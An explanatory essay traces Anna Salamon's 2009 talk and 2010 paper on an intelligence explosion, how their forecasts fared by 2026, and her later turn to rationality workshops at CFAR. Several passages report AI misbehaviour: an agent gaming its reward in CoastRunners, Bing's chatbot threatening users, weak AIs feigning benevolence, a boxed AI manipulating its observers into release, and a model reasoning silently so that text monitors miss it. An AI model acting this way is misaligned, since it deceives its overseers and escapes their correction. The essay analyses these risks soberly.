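# Anna Salamon's move from intelligence-explosion forecasting to rationality training

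## The 2009 talk: four claims about an intelligence explosion

Anna Salamon is a researcher and teacher who in 2008 joined the effort to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). She later recalled that the equivalent of perhaps five people worked on the problem full-time that year. Since 2012 she has worked mainly on the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on thinking and deciding.

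Salamon was a researcher at NASA, according to Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009*, before she joined the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a nonprofit that renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The charity evaluator GiveWell wrote in *Singularity Summit* (2010) that the institute's mission was to lower the risks of creating AI that far exceeds human abilities. In an interview with GiveWell (2011), the institute listed four full-time employees, of whom Salamon earned the least, at $36,000 a year.

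SIAI's central concern was an intelligence explosion, a process in which AI systems design better AI systems and quickly become far more capable than humans. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the term in 1965. He imagined a machine that surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still.

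On 3 October 2009 Salamon opened SIAI's annual Singularity Summit in New York with *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, a talk on whether people could influence such an event beforehand. She made four claims: that intelligence can transform the world, that an intelligence explosion may be sudden, that an uncontrolled one would kill us, and that a controlled one could save us. The transcript is rough, but a blog summary from the same day with the same title (Wood 2009) lists the same four claims.

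Salamon began by saying that she did not know when AI would arrive, who would build it, or what precautions they would take. The largest unknown was what kind of mind it would be. Borrowing an image from her SIAI colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, she drew human minds as a dot in a vast space of possible minds, and compared generalising about AI to generalising about all animals that are not starfish. She therefore looked for features that would recur across most of the ways events could go, as eyes and energy storage probably would if evolution ran again. For the same reason, she set aside Moore's law (that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years) and other models of accelerating change. The drawback of such a general argument is that hardly any single event could refute it, because it covers nearly every kind of mind and names no date.

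### Intelligence can transform the world

Salamon compared intelligence to Archimedes' lever. For almost any goal, some other arrangement of the world would be better than the present one. A smarter agent is better at working out what that arrangement is and how to reach it, even when starting with little power. Humans used intelligence this way to get from stone tools to Starbucks.

Salamon used AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent, to show how far intelligence could in principle extend above the human level. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations. It discards the programs that contradict what it has seen and gives each of the others a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so a program ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. It then takes the action with the highest expected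 total reward under this weighted mixture. Salamon said AIXI could work out the laws of physics from a video clip of the auditorium because it uses every pattern in its data.

No computer can run AIXI, because it sums over infinitely many programs and no general procedure can tell which of them will ever finish. Salamon called it a theoretical toy. It shows that the scale of intelligence does not stop near the human level, but not how far up the scale a buildable machine would get. She also addressed the objection that people can, in one sense, already think whatever a machine can, since a person with enough patience can follow any program step by step. She answered that intelligence means responding to events as they happen, and a mind that needs aeons to work through one second of another mind's thought cannot do that.

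Salamon's evidence about real machines came from human origins. Evolution raised intelligence slowly and blindly until, perhaps 100,000 years ago, people were just clever enough to build up a culture. Culture then advanced much faster than evolution could. On this view, humans are at the bottom of the range of general intelligence because they were the first creatures to reach it. This is a good reason to expect that greater intelligence is possible, but it doesn't show how hard it would be to achieve.

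Salamon also had to explain how an AI that is only software could begin to act on the physical world. She argued that controlling the pixels on a screen would be enough, because people can talk each other into a great deal, as romantic partners do. A sufficiently smart AI could therefore persuade humans to do physical work for it until it had built machinery that made them unnecessary.

In the last step, Salamon argued that an agent past a certain level of ability would do well to build a still smarter system that shares its goals. This would help with almost any aim, just as sleep, an education and friends help a child who has not yet chosen a career. The argument assumes that AIs will have stable long-term goals. *The Intelligence Explosion*, an extended abstract that Salamon later wrote with the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives two reasons to expect this. The first is that systems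 that choose actions by their predicted outcomes are useful, so people will hand more and more decisions to them. The second, which applies only once such a system exists, is that it will tend to build stronger systems with the same aim, which makes the pattern hard to leave.

### The explosion may be sudden

Salamon gave several reasons why digital minds might run and develop much faster than human ones. Things change at very different speeds (drops of water in seconds, continents over hundreds of millions of years), and human thought runs at just one of them. If someone had a working emulation of a human brain, a detailed copy in software, five times the hardware might make it think about five times as fast. Digital minds would also be easy to copy, a point she credited to Steve Rayhawk. Making the first would be hard, but after that, making another would only require copying a file. If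 the first cost a million dollars a day to run, there would be few copies. If it could run on an ordinary computer, billions of suitable machines would already exist, and the copies could earn money or do AI research.

The next advantage is editing. Raising a human takes twenty years and often gives surprising results. An experimenter could change a software mind and test the change in minutes, then keep and copy the variants that did best at, for example, mathematics. The last advantage is feedback, since smarter AIs would be better at making AIs smarter.

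Software has clear advantages over brains in speed, copying and editing. The argument depends more on the feedback, which is much less certain because each improvement may also be harder to find than the one before. Salamon did not estimate how these effects would balance, and she kept to the word "may". Wood likewise recorded the point as a possibility that we cannot rule out.

Salamon and Bostrom went further, judging the range of scenarios without a fairly rapid takeoff (AI's progress from roughly human level to far above it) to be comparatively small, though not negligible. They also noted that in early prehistory, human infrastructure took on the order of a million years to grow enough to support another million people at subsistence level. By 5000 BC it took two centuries, and the modern world economy adds that much capacity every ninety minutes. They said these speed-ups do not show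 that AI will bring another, only that today's pace is not guaranteed to last. Whether a takeoff would be fast depends partly on whether general intelligence rests on simple principles, a question Salamon took up in a 2010 paper.

### An uncontrolled explosion would destroy what people value

The two records of the talk differ slightly on how strong this claim was. In the transcript, Salamon first says that an uncontrolled explosion "would" kill us and later that it "could". Wood wrote down "would", and Salamon's argument is meant to support that stronger claim.

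The argument starts from the observation that most ways of rearranging a person, or a person's surroundings, would kill that person. Salamon saw that this is not enough, since an AI would not choose arrangements at random. The argument also depends on how many of the arrangements an AI might want would leave people intact. She went through the reasons for hope that others had offered. Some thought an AI would keep humans as trading partners, but humans would then have to be the best trading partners it could make out of the same matter. Others expected it to ignore humans as humans ignore ants, but humans have left less of nature alone as they have found more uses for it. An AI interested in human culture might still replace it with something better, as a programmer rewrites tangled old code.

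Salamon then argued that an AI would be as unlikely to share our values by chance as aliens would be to speak our language. People like fruit and dung beetles like dung because of molecules and receptors that a designer of minds could set either way. She held that the same is true of curiosity, play and love.

The comparison works only if human goals have little influence on the process that produces an AI's goals. Salamon made an exception for minds specifically designed to be safe. Salamon and Bostrom did not expect such minds by default, because designers can get useful early systems out of many different goals, and AIs with many different goals would imitate benevolence while they were weak. The first AI to improve itself powerfully might therefore have goals that nobody had chosen carefully.

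### A controlled explosion could save us

Salamon argued that nobody can control an intelligence explosion once it has started. Ronald Bailey, Reason's science correspondent, reported from the summit in *Will Our Robot Overlords Be Friendly?* that she compared the attempt to putting a leash on an exploding atomic bomb. People could only choose beforehand which kind of explosion to set off. Salamon argued that this was not hopeless even if possible minds are too varied to predict. A bridge builder does not need to predict how every possible bridge would behave, only to find one design whose behaviour is predictable. AI designers likewise need a single predictable mind that reliably does what people want.

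Salamon's approach relied on giving the AI the right goals, not on confining it. Most people do not want to kill anyone and would refuse a pill that made them want to. On this view, an AI with the right goals would protect them in the same way, perhaps more reliably, since its design could be less messy than a human brain. At the same summit, according to Reason, the philosopher David Chalmers proposed starting the AI in a sealed computing environment, watching how it developed, and releasing it only if it turned out well. The inventor Ray Kurzweil objected that the AI would notice its observers and manipulate them into letting it out. Salamon's approach does not require people to outwit the AI, but its safety depends entirely on the goals.

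Here Salamon brought up the sorcerer's apprentice, whose magic does exactly what he orders. To those who feared a pleasant but frozen utopia, she replied that if people would regret such a future, an AI with their real values would not bring it about. This holds only if designers can get those values into the machine, which is the hard part. Salamon acknowledged that they would have to get it right the first time. The bridge comparison is weakest here, because engineers learned to build predictable bridges partly from the ones that fell down. She suggested beginning with moral psychology, human decision-making and the theory of prediction.

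### Reception at the summit

About 900 people attended, by Reason's count, and those who wrote about the talk were mostly unmoved. Khan, in *Singularity Summit 2009*, already knew SIAI's work, found the argument "not too surprising", and thought Salamon hurried the end, where she explained what could be done. The sceptical liveblogger for The New Atlantis called the talk a "fairly standard" speech about promise and peril. The next day Wood, in *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation*, named Chalmers the star of the opening day and said that the other speakers had mainly covered material he had heard before. Popular Science gave the talk more room, but reported that Salamon called smarter-than-human AI inevitable, a claim found in neither the transcript nor Wood's summary.

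The audience did not adopt her priorities either. The investor Peter Thiel, an SIAI supporter, asked people at the summit to raise their hands for the scenario that worried them most. Bailey guessed that 5 percent chose robots killing everyone and 30 percent chose the singularity taking too long. His guesses for the seven options add up to 110 percent, so they are rough, but the gap between these two is wide. The New Atlantis reported that Salamon also gave the summit's closing talk, on the importance of knowing what matters.

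### From the talk to the 2012 chapter

Salamon and Bostrom had written that broadly human-level AI "may be created" in this century, without attaching a probability. The full chapter appeared in 2012 as *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, with Luke Muehlhauser, then SIAI's executive director, replacing Bostrom as Salamon's co-author. Muehlhauser and Salamon argued that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, and a good chance that an intelligence explosion would then produce vastly superhuman AI. They used the milder of the talk's two wordings about the danger, writing that an uncontrolled explosion *could* destroy everything we value.

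The practical advice also became more definite. In their abstract, Salamon and Bostrom had called for technical research on AI designs that stay friendly to humans, and for social science on how to avoid an arms race that would make developers careless. Muehlhauser and Salamon recommended "differential intellectual progress", which means advancing work that reduces risk ahead of work that increases it. This was a usable rule for choosing projects in a field with so few people, though it requires telling the two kinds of work apart in advance.

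### How the claims have aged

Salamon gave no date in her talk, so she avoided a failed forecast like Itamar Arel's. Arel told the same summit that general AI was perhaps ten years away, and Khan reported that most of the audience disagreed in a show of hands. The audience was right, as general AI had not arrived by 2019. The 2012 chapter's range has more than seventy years left, so nobody can yet call it wrong, but it now looks cautious. A commenter on *The AI people have been right a lot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, had once dismissed AI as a "nothingburger" and thought a forecast of human-level AI by 2047 absurdly optimistic. The commenter now believes that the AI safety community was right about progress, and if anything too pessimistic about its pace, but treats the risk as a separate debate. This is only one person's change of mind, but the distinction is sound, because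 fast progress supports the chapter's view of timing and does little to show that the result will be dangerous.

Salamon has stayed uncertain about dates. In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022), she wrote that the period of highest risk might be only a couple of years off or more than thirty. She added that AI may well kill us and may well not. That is milder than what she said in the 2009 talk, although there she was speaking only of an explosion that nobody controls.

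The idea that an AI could act through people has become easier to believe. In 2009 Salamon supported it only with an analogy to couples. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, became convinced through conversation that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. He argued its case in public, and Google later dismissed him. LaMDA was far weaker than today's models, and nothing suggests that it had a plan. Salamon's scenario requires much more than convincing one engineer. People would have to keep working for an AI, perhaps for months and against their own interests, until it could do without them, and Lemoine's case doesn't settle whether that is possible.

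Her comparison of human values to a language that aliens would not speak has aged badly. Language models speak human languages fluently and give recognisable answers when asked what people value. They are trained on huge amounts of human writing, so they are not random draws from the space of possible minds. Salamon still uses the word "alien", however. In *Ethical Design Patterns*, Salamon (2025) listed several competing rules of thumb. One was to get to know an alien intelligence that is not immediately dangerous, and she gave today's language models as the example. In the same essay, she still favoured a rule that companies should probably not build something if most experts think it has a more than 10 percent chance of killing everyone.

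Being able to state a value is also different from acting on it, and the danger she described in 2009 lay in what an AI aims at. Training by reward can give an AI a different aim from the one its designers intended. OpenAI trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which gives points for hitting targets along the course. The designers wanted the agent to win the race, but because they rewarded it for points, it learned to circle in one spot and keep hitting the same targets instead of finishing. The agent was simple and had learned nothing from human writing, so this example doesn't show how often the problem occurs in language models.

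Released systems have misbehaved too. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users and urged a New York Times reporter to leave his wife, and Microsoft responded by limiting conversation length. This behaviour is evidence that a model that can describe good conduct may not reliably follow it. It is weaker evidence for the single-minded optimiser of the 2009 talk, because a chatbot can misbehave in a long conversation without having a long-term goal of its own.

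If Salamon and Bostrom were right that weak AIs with many different goals would imitate benevolence, then good behaviour in today's models is poor evidence of how stronger ones would behave. For the same reason, their claim is very hard to refute with any system that people can still switch off. Microsoft could rein in its chatbot because the chatbot could not stop it. Testing whether an AI with haphazard goals would leave people alive would require a far more capable system, and according to Salamon, its designers would not get a second try.

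## The 2010 paper: does general intelligence rest on simple principles?

In her 2009 talk, Salamon left open how quickly improvements in AI would become harder to find. Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010) took a different approach to the problem in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*. They argued that many disputes about the future of AI depend at least partly on an unknown they called the intelligibility of intelligence. It is high if a few simple principles, like those of physics, are enough to derive efficient algorithms for general intelligence, and low if such algorithms have to be a collection of special-case tricks. The definition specifies efficient algorithms because a simple algorithm that needs infinite computing power would not help anyone build an AI.

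"How Intelligible Is Intelligence?" contrasts two views. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, guessed that building AI would take "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects", with the big engineering project coming after the conceptual breakthroughs. On this view, a compact theory of intelligence exists, but researchers have yet to find it. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby compared the human mind to a Swiss army knife, a set of separate tools that evolved for the particular problems our ancestors faced. If they are right, there is no simple theory to find, and AI will advance as researchers collect techniques for one domain after another.

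### Six forecasts and their opposites

The more intelligible AI design is, the more strongly Salamon and her co-authors expected six things:

1. Human-level AI will come from a conceptual breakthrough, and not from gradual growth in hardware or a gradual build-up of special-case tricks.
2. It will therefore arrive without much warning.
3. If progress comes through neuroscience, researchers will learn enough to build brain-inspired AI before they can copy a whole brain in software (whole brain emulation).
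4. Superhuman AIs will have a large advantage over humans in designing still more powerful AI algorithms.
5. AI may therefore improve rather suddenly once it is past the human level.
6. People may be able to understand intelligence well enough to design transparent systems, far above the human level, that they can show to be safe.

If AI design is not very intelligible, Salamon and her co-authors expected gradual progress based on black boxes, systems whose inner workings nobody can follow. Designers would copy rules of thumb from the brain, because repeating evolution's search for a brain design would take too much computing. These systems would be too complicated to prove safe or control in advance.

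The authors stated most of these links with little argument, but the reasoning is easy to fill in. People can follow hardware trends for years, but they can't tell how close they are to finding a missing idea. Someone who understands why the brain works can use the principle and ignore the biological detail. A new principle might also improve a whole system at once, whereas a system made of tricks needs a new trick for each task. High intelligibility would therefore raise the risk of an abrupt explosion, but it would also give designers their best chance of building the single predictable mind that Salamon had called for in 2009.

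### The evidence available in 2010

Salamon and her co-authors began with theory, counting ordinary computers as evidence for intelligibility. Any AI must run on some hardware, and fairly simple hardware designs already handle a huge range of tasks. The Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a universal computer can carry out any step-by-step procedure, explains only part of this success, because it doesn't cover how much time, memory and code the procedure needs on a real machine.

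Universal induction, the method of prediction behind AIXI, also suggests that general intelligence may rest on simple principles. Given infinite computing power and ever more data, a program that fits in 100 lines of Python will predict any source at least as well as any computable predictor. Hutter also described an algorithm that searches for other algorithms. On any problem in a given class, its running time is at most five times the shortest time limit that anyone could prove for a solution, plus an impractically large constant. These results show that simple recipes for intelligence exist if computing power is unlimited, but the paper notes that they do not show whether any simple recipe would work with a practical amount of computing power.

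The No Free Lunch theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready show that no learning method beats any other when performance is averaged over all possible worlds. A method does well only when its assumptions suit the world it is used in. Human success might therefore come from narrow tuning to ancestral life. But a general ability is still possible if the same regularities run through many different tasks, and Salamon and her co-authors concluded that general intelligence depends on such regularities.

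In 1967 Manuel Blum proved his speedup theorem, which shows that some computable functions have no fastest program, because for every program that computes such a function there is a much faster one. Salamon and her co-authors inferred from this that no procedure for speeding up other computations has unlimited power. They suggested that for some physical processes, there may be no quicker way to predict the outcome than to let the process run. The step from mathematics to physics is speculative. Even if it is right, it rules out only a mind that can predict everything, so minds well above the human level would still be possible.

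The paper then discusses evidence from animals. If intelligence is intelligible, evolution should be able to raise it by adding more copies of existing brain structures, as an engineer speeds up a parallel computer by adding circuits. If it is a collection of special cases, no simple mutation should help much, just as no simple edit to the first half of the Manhattan phone book will produce the numbers in the second half. Brain size does correlate with intelligence among humans, among rats and across species, which supports the first view. The evidence is not decisive, because a bigger brain also has room for more special-purpose circuits.

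Complex learning evolved separately in cephalopods, crows, parrots, elephants and primates, which suggests that it was fairly easy to reach from the flatworm-like ancestor humans share with octopuses. Against this, the paper cited the economist Robin Hanson's work on whether nervous systems themselves needed a very unlikely coincidence. Creatures that can ask this question will always live on a planet where nervous systems evolved, so the fact that they evolved on Earth isn't evidence that this was likely.

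The remaining evidence was mixed. Humans are excellent at seeing and finding their way but poor at long mental arithmetic, which suggests that the mind relies on specialised tools. But people also reuse those tools, for example by picturing an abstract idea, so enough specific abilities may add up to something like general intelligence. Human culture has gained both from general methods, such as science and markets, and from special-case inventions, such as potato farming, plastics and Arabic numerals. AI research up to 2010 had advanced through both general structures, such as Bayesian networks, and special tricks, such as Google's PageRank.

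Salamon and her coauthors wrote that the results "weakly suggest" that AI methods may be relatively intelligible and that takeoff may therefore be relatively abrupt, but they called the evidence extremely preliminary. They said better evidence could come from studying animal intelligence, measuring how much different cultural innovations had helped, and building practical approximations of universal induction.

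### How the forecasts have fared

All six forecasts depend on intelligence being highly intelligible. If one turns out wrong, that is evidence against either high intelligibility or the authors' inference from it to the forecast.

| Forecast under high intelligibility | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Conceptual breakthrough | Partly right: general methods won, with a great deal of hardware |
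| Little warning | Mostly wrong about AI in general, better about specific abilities |
| Brain-inspired AI before brain emulation | Right about the order, but neuroscience was not the main route |
| Large AI advantage in designing AI | Early signs, of disputed size |
| Sudden growth past the human level | Open, though progress has sped up |
| Systems transparent enough to show safe | Not achieved |

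Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust billions of numbers in a neural network until it is good at predicting the next piece of text in a vast collection. Then, in reinforcement learning, they reward the model for doing tasks well. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most of today's techniques harness the intelligence that comes from "a much simpler and less interpretable process", which is training a predictor on a very large body of data. This is much closer to McCarthy's picture than to the Swiss army knife. It also resembles universal induction, another general method of prediction, though nobody has shown that today's training approximates it closely.

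The role of hardware is harder to judge. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan believes that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations each. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. The reported gains from algorithms support the 2010 paper's emphasis on ideas over hardware, but they are weaker evidence for a single breakthrough, because algorithmic progress can also be the sum of many small improvements, each of which someone had to test on expensive machines.

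The world has had some warning of human-level AI. The companies building it discuss the danger publicly, and 机器之心 reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Specific abilities are much harder to foresee. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of predictive skill. Outsiders also learn of advances late. In November, Anthropic had an unreleased model that scored 186.3 on its internal capability index, which combines many benchmarks, while its best released model scored 179.4.

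Nobody has emulated a human brain, so artificial systems came first, as the authors expected. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram does not show how each cell behaves. But the forecast applied only if AI progress came through neuroscience. Artificial neural networks borrowed a loose idea from biology decades ago, and discoveries about why the brain works have contributed little to their recent gains. The fact that artificial systems came first is therefore only weak evidence for the authors' reasoning.

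Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that AI systems are increasingly used to build their successors. The most detailed outside study is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR warned that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

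METR attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below 50 percent. His model makes software progress proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45, where labour includes work done by AI. Doubling the rate of progress would take about 3.5 times as much labour if research compute stayed fixed, but only twice as much if compute also doubled. Faster AI researchers would give a company good reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and Tadepalli argues that METR's figure leaves out the contribution of that extra compute. The forecast was about superhuman AIs. Today's systems already help substantially with AI research, but their contribution does not show how large a superhuman system's advantage would be.

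**Suddenness.** The evidence on speed comes partly from pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that came next. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models tested on the same sample of the company's code. Until early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. From February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

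Anthropic's curve steepened less. By 机器之心's figures, its models' loss fell by 0.034 in the 23 months from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 0.025 in seven months of 2026, about 2.4 times the earlier monthly rate. The later figure includes an unreleased model. The two companies test on different text, so only the trends are comparable.

There is also an ordinary explanation for OpenAI's jump. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a set of comments on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of normal human research at once, in which case the jump would mostly be catching up. Mowshowitz likewise attributes OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 almost entirely to training after the pretraining stage. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts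 this but notes that the test sample is small.

Broader measures show a smaller acceleration. The research organisation Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its capability index began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures. The exception was based on a machine-learning test with few attempts and no outside tools. This acceleration is far from the abrupt takeoff that the 2010 paper considered.

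The measures also rank models differently. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had losses between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) raise a deeper objection to any talk of growth "past the human level". They define general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. They argue that there is no unbiased way to combine performance across all those goals and environments into one number, so equally reasonable scales would rank the same systems differently. An AI can be far better than humans at some tasks and fail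 at others that look easy. If they are right, there may be no clear moment when AI passes the human level, and so no clear point from which to time a takeoff. This is a good objection to the wording of the forecast but a weaker one to the worry behind it, because we can measure how fast AI takes over AI research without ranking minds by overall intelligence.

The transparency forecast has the worst record so far. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but has moved towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith describes a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering at Google DeepMind in 2025. Anthropic changed direction partly because of urgency. Lindsey writes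 that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor only its text may miss more.

Developers test behaviour instead. 机器之心 reports that in Anthropic's automated audits, four recent models showed less misaligned behaviour as their pretrained base grew stronger, with scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. The largest model also showed the most awareness of being tested, which makes its good score harder to trust. Even a reliable score would fall far short of the demonstration of safety that Salamon and her co-authors hoped simple principles would allow.

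### Simple methods, opaque systems

One way to explain this mixed record is that the 2010 paper does not distinguish between the method for producing intelligence and the system that results, and later work showed that the first can be simple even if the second is not. Natural selection takes a few sentences to explain, but it produced brains, which nobody can explain so briefly. Similarly, the procedure for training a language model is general and compact, but it produces a mass of numbers that no one designed.

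Large animal brains and the repeated evolution of learning suggest that a blind search can reach intelligence fairly easily, but they are not evidence that anyone could understand the result. The authors could therefore have been right that simple methods are powerful and still wrong to expect transparent systems. Whether intelligence turned out to be "intelligible" depends on whether the algorithm in their definition is the training procedure or the trained network.

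The need for hardware also gave the public time to notice, because companies had to build up computing power over years. Even very fast AI researchers may have to wait for machines to test their ideas for better algorithms, as Tadepalli's formula implies. The low-intelligibility set was right about black boxes and the lack of proofs, but it missed that developers would run an enormous automated search rather than mainly copy rules of thumb from the brain. That search was much like the evolutionary one that the authors had expected to require too much computing power.

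A defender of the paper could reply that the decisive breakthrough is still to come. Children learn to speak from far less language than a model needs, so a much more efficient method probably exists. If AI researchers found one, capability could jump on hardware companies already own. Kaplan thinks a developer may be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 operations, which makes such a jump easier to imagine. The reply is a strong defense of the forecasts about sudden growth and AI designing AI, since both concern systems beyond the human level.

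It is weaker for the forecast that there would be little warning. A later jump could still surprise people by its timing or size, but it would come after years of public progress and public debate about the risk. On transparency, the 2010 paper says only that it "may be humanly possible" to build powerful systems that people can understand, and nobody has shown that it isn't. Companies have built very capable systems without that understanding, so they have less commercial reason to wait for it.

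## Why Salamon turned to rationality training

If people can influence an intelligence explosion only before it starts, much depends on how well a small number of them think beforehand. Salamon addressed this problem in *How much it matters to know what matters*, the closing talk of the 2009 summit, and it gradually became her main work.

### The closing talk of 2009

Salamon told the audience that people mostly act from roles and habits, not from goals. The New Atlantis reported her example of students who spend four years in medical school because they find the role of doctor important, without first doing basic research on salaries. She recommended writing down rough estimates and using them to decide. The magazine's liveblogger objected that a role can itself be a goal, and asked whether Salamon spoke at conferences purely for the money. This is a fair point about the example, but the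 advice still applies, because someone who wants to be a doctor for its own sake can still estimate what it will cost and how likely they are to enjoy it.

An attendee's account, Foresight Institute's *Yet More Thoughts on the Singularity Summit*, describes the talk as being about how much time to spend thinking about what to think about. The usual rule is that more thought is worthwhile if the chance that it changes a decision, multiplied by the resulting improvement, is greater than the cost of the thinking. When a decision might affect billions of lives, even a small chance of improving it justifies a lot of thought. Salamon therefore needed a rough idea of the stakes. *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*, a LessWrong post inspired by the talk, lists her figures:

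- an 80 percent chance that someone eventually builds AI, if nothing else kills humanity first
- an 80 percent chance that AI without safeguards would kill us
- a 40 percent chance that people manage to build safeguards
- a 30 percent chance that current work is what saves us

Multiplying these gives 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 ≈ 0.077, which the post rounds down to 7 percent. This is the chance that current work would save the world, not the chance of the world ending, as The New Atlantis guessed. With about 7 billion people alive, it amounts to roughly 500 million expected lives saved. On the same figures, the chance that AI kills everyone is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 38 percent.

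Salamon then estimated that $100 of funding would save roughly 800 lives. In 2009 GiveWell used conservative assumptions to estimate that one of its best charities would save lives for under $1,000 each. Her estimate was about 8,000 times more cost-effective than $1,000 per life. A gap that large is a reason to doubt her inputs, especially the 30 percent, which would mean that the work of very few people accounted for a large share of any success. One commenter on the LessWrong post called such probabilities "entirely devoid of content".

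Rough numbers can still show which question to answer next, as they did in the LessWrong post. Its author gave a 20 percent chance to AI being conceptually clean and a 60 percent chance to it being messy, which is close to the question that Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár later asked about intelligibility. The author estimated that current work had a 1.4 percent chance of saving the world through clean AI and a 1.8 percent chance through messy AI, so the two cases mattered about equally. But they called for different actions, since discouraging research on messy AI would do harm if AI turned out to be messy. The author concluded that the best thing to find out was which case was true, and that conclusion would hold even if the numbers were far off.

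Salamon ended by telling people to think "damn hard" about the benefits and risks, and to fund AI research and SIAI. Foresight's attendee agreed that the field needed more effort, but argued that if humans decide as badly as she said, machines have "a low bar" to clear and people should put AI to use without delay. Salamon instead tried to improve how people made decisions.

### Why people miss their own goals

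In the 2010 LessWrong post *Humans are not automatically strategic*, Salamon tried to explain why people choose so badly. An eight-year-old will fail a calculus test because most possible answers are wrong and nothing guides the child to the right ones, so there is no need to suppose a hidden fear of success. Salamon thought adults pursue their goals in much the same way. Most courses of action achieve very little, and neither evolution nor culture has pushed people hard enough towards the few that work. For example, some people type with two fingers for hours every day and never try a typing tutor, and others train for years "to make money" without spending a few hours comparing salaries.

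Salamon listed eight things that people do not do automatically: ask what they are trying to achieve, ask how they could tell whether they had achieved it, become curious about information that would help, gather that information, test many different methods, put most of their effort into the best ones, check that they really want the goal, and arrange their surroundings to keep themselves motivated.

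Salamon thinks the failure occurs because the part of the mind that reasons in words has limited control over the part that drives behaviour. She could know that the glass floor of a tall building was safe without feeling safe on it, but she could come to feel safe by walking across it often enough. The post thus adds to the talk a mechanism for the failure and the idea that practice can change it. Her evidence was informal. She knew people much more strategic than she was, and she asked readers whether they had trained themselves and how. One commenter was frustrated that most of the replies debated the analysis and proposed nothing to try, and thought that the self-help world was far ahead of LessWrong in practice.

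SIAI soon tried teaching in person. In a 2011 fundraising appeal, *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge*, it called its first Rationality Minicamp "wildly successful", though a fundraising appeal is weak evidence of success. The camps let instructors explore Salamon's question about self-training with a group.

### CFAR and its workshops

Salamon founded CFAR in 2012 with Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality*. Galef was its president until 2016, when Salamon took over. In *What's going on at CFAR?* (2025), Salamon recalls that she first took up the work at Yudkowsky's suggestion.

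A CFAR workshop is a four-and-a-half-day retreat for about 25 guests, with about a dozen staff and volunteers. Guests take classes on specific techniques and spend much of the remaining time applying them to problems in their own lives. Salamon (2016), in *Why CFAR's Mission?*, explained that CFAR spent its first six months experimenting with one-hour, three-hour and one-day classes before it ran an immersive workshop. Guests at the longer residential events were much more likely to give high scores when asked if they were glad they came. Staff also thought that conversations became more honest as the days went on, and that people away from their email were freer to question whether they wanted to stay in their careers.

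One reader objected that crash courses are a poor way to learn, since people remember material better when they space out their practice. Salamon agreed that she would not choose the format for memorising facts, but said it worked better than anything else CFAR had found for teaching a way of thinking. She added that CFAR followed up with emails, calls and meetings of former participants. Her data show that people liked the residential format, but not that they thought better afterwards.

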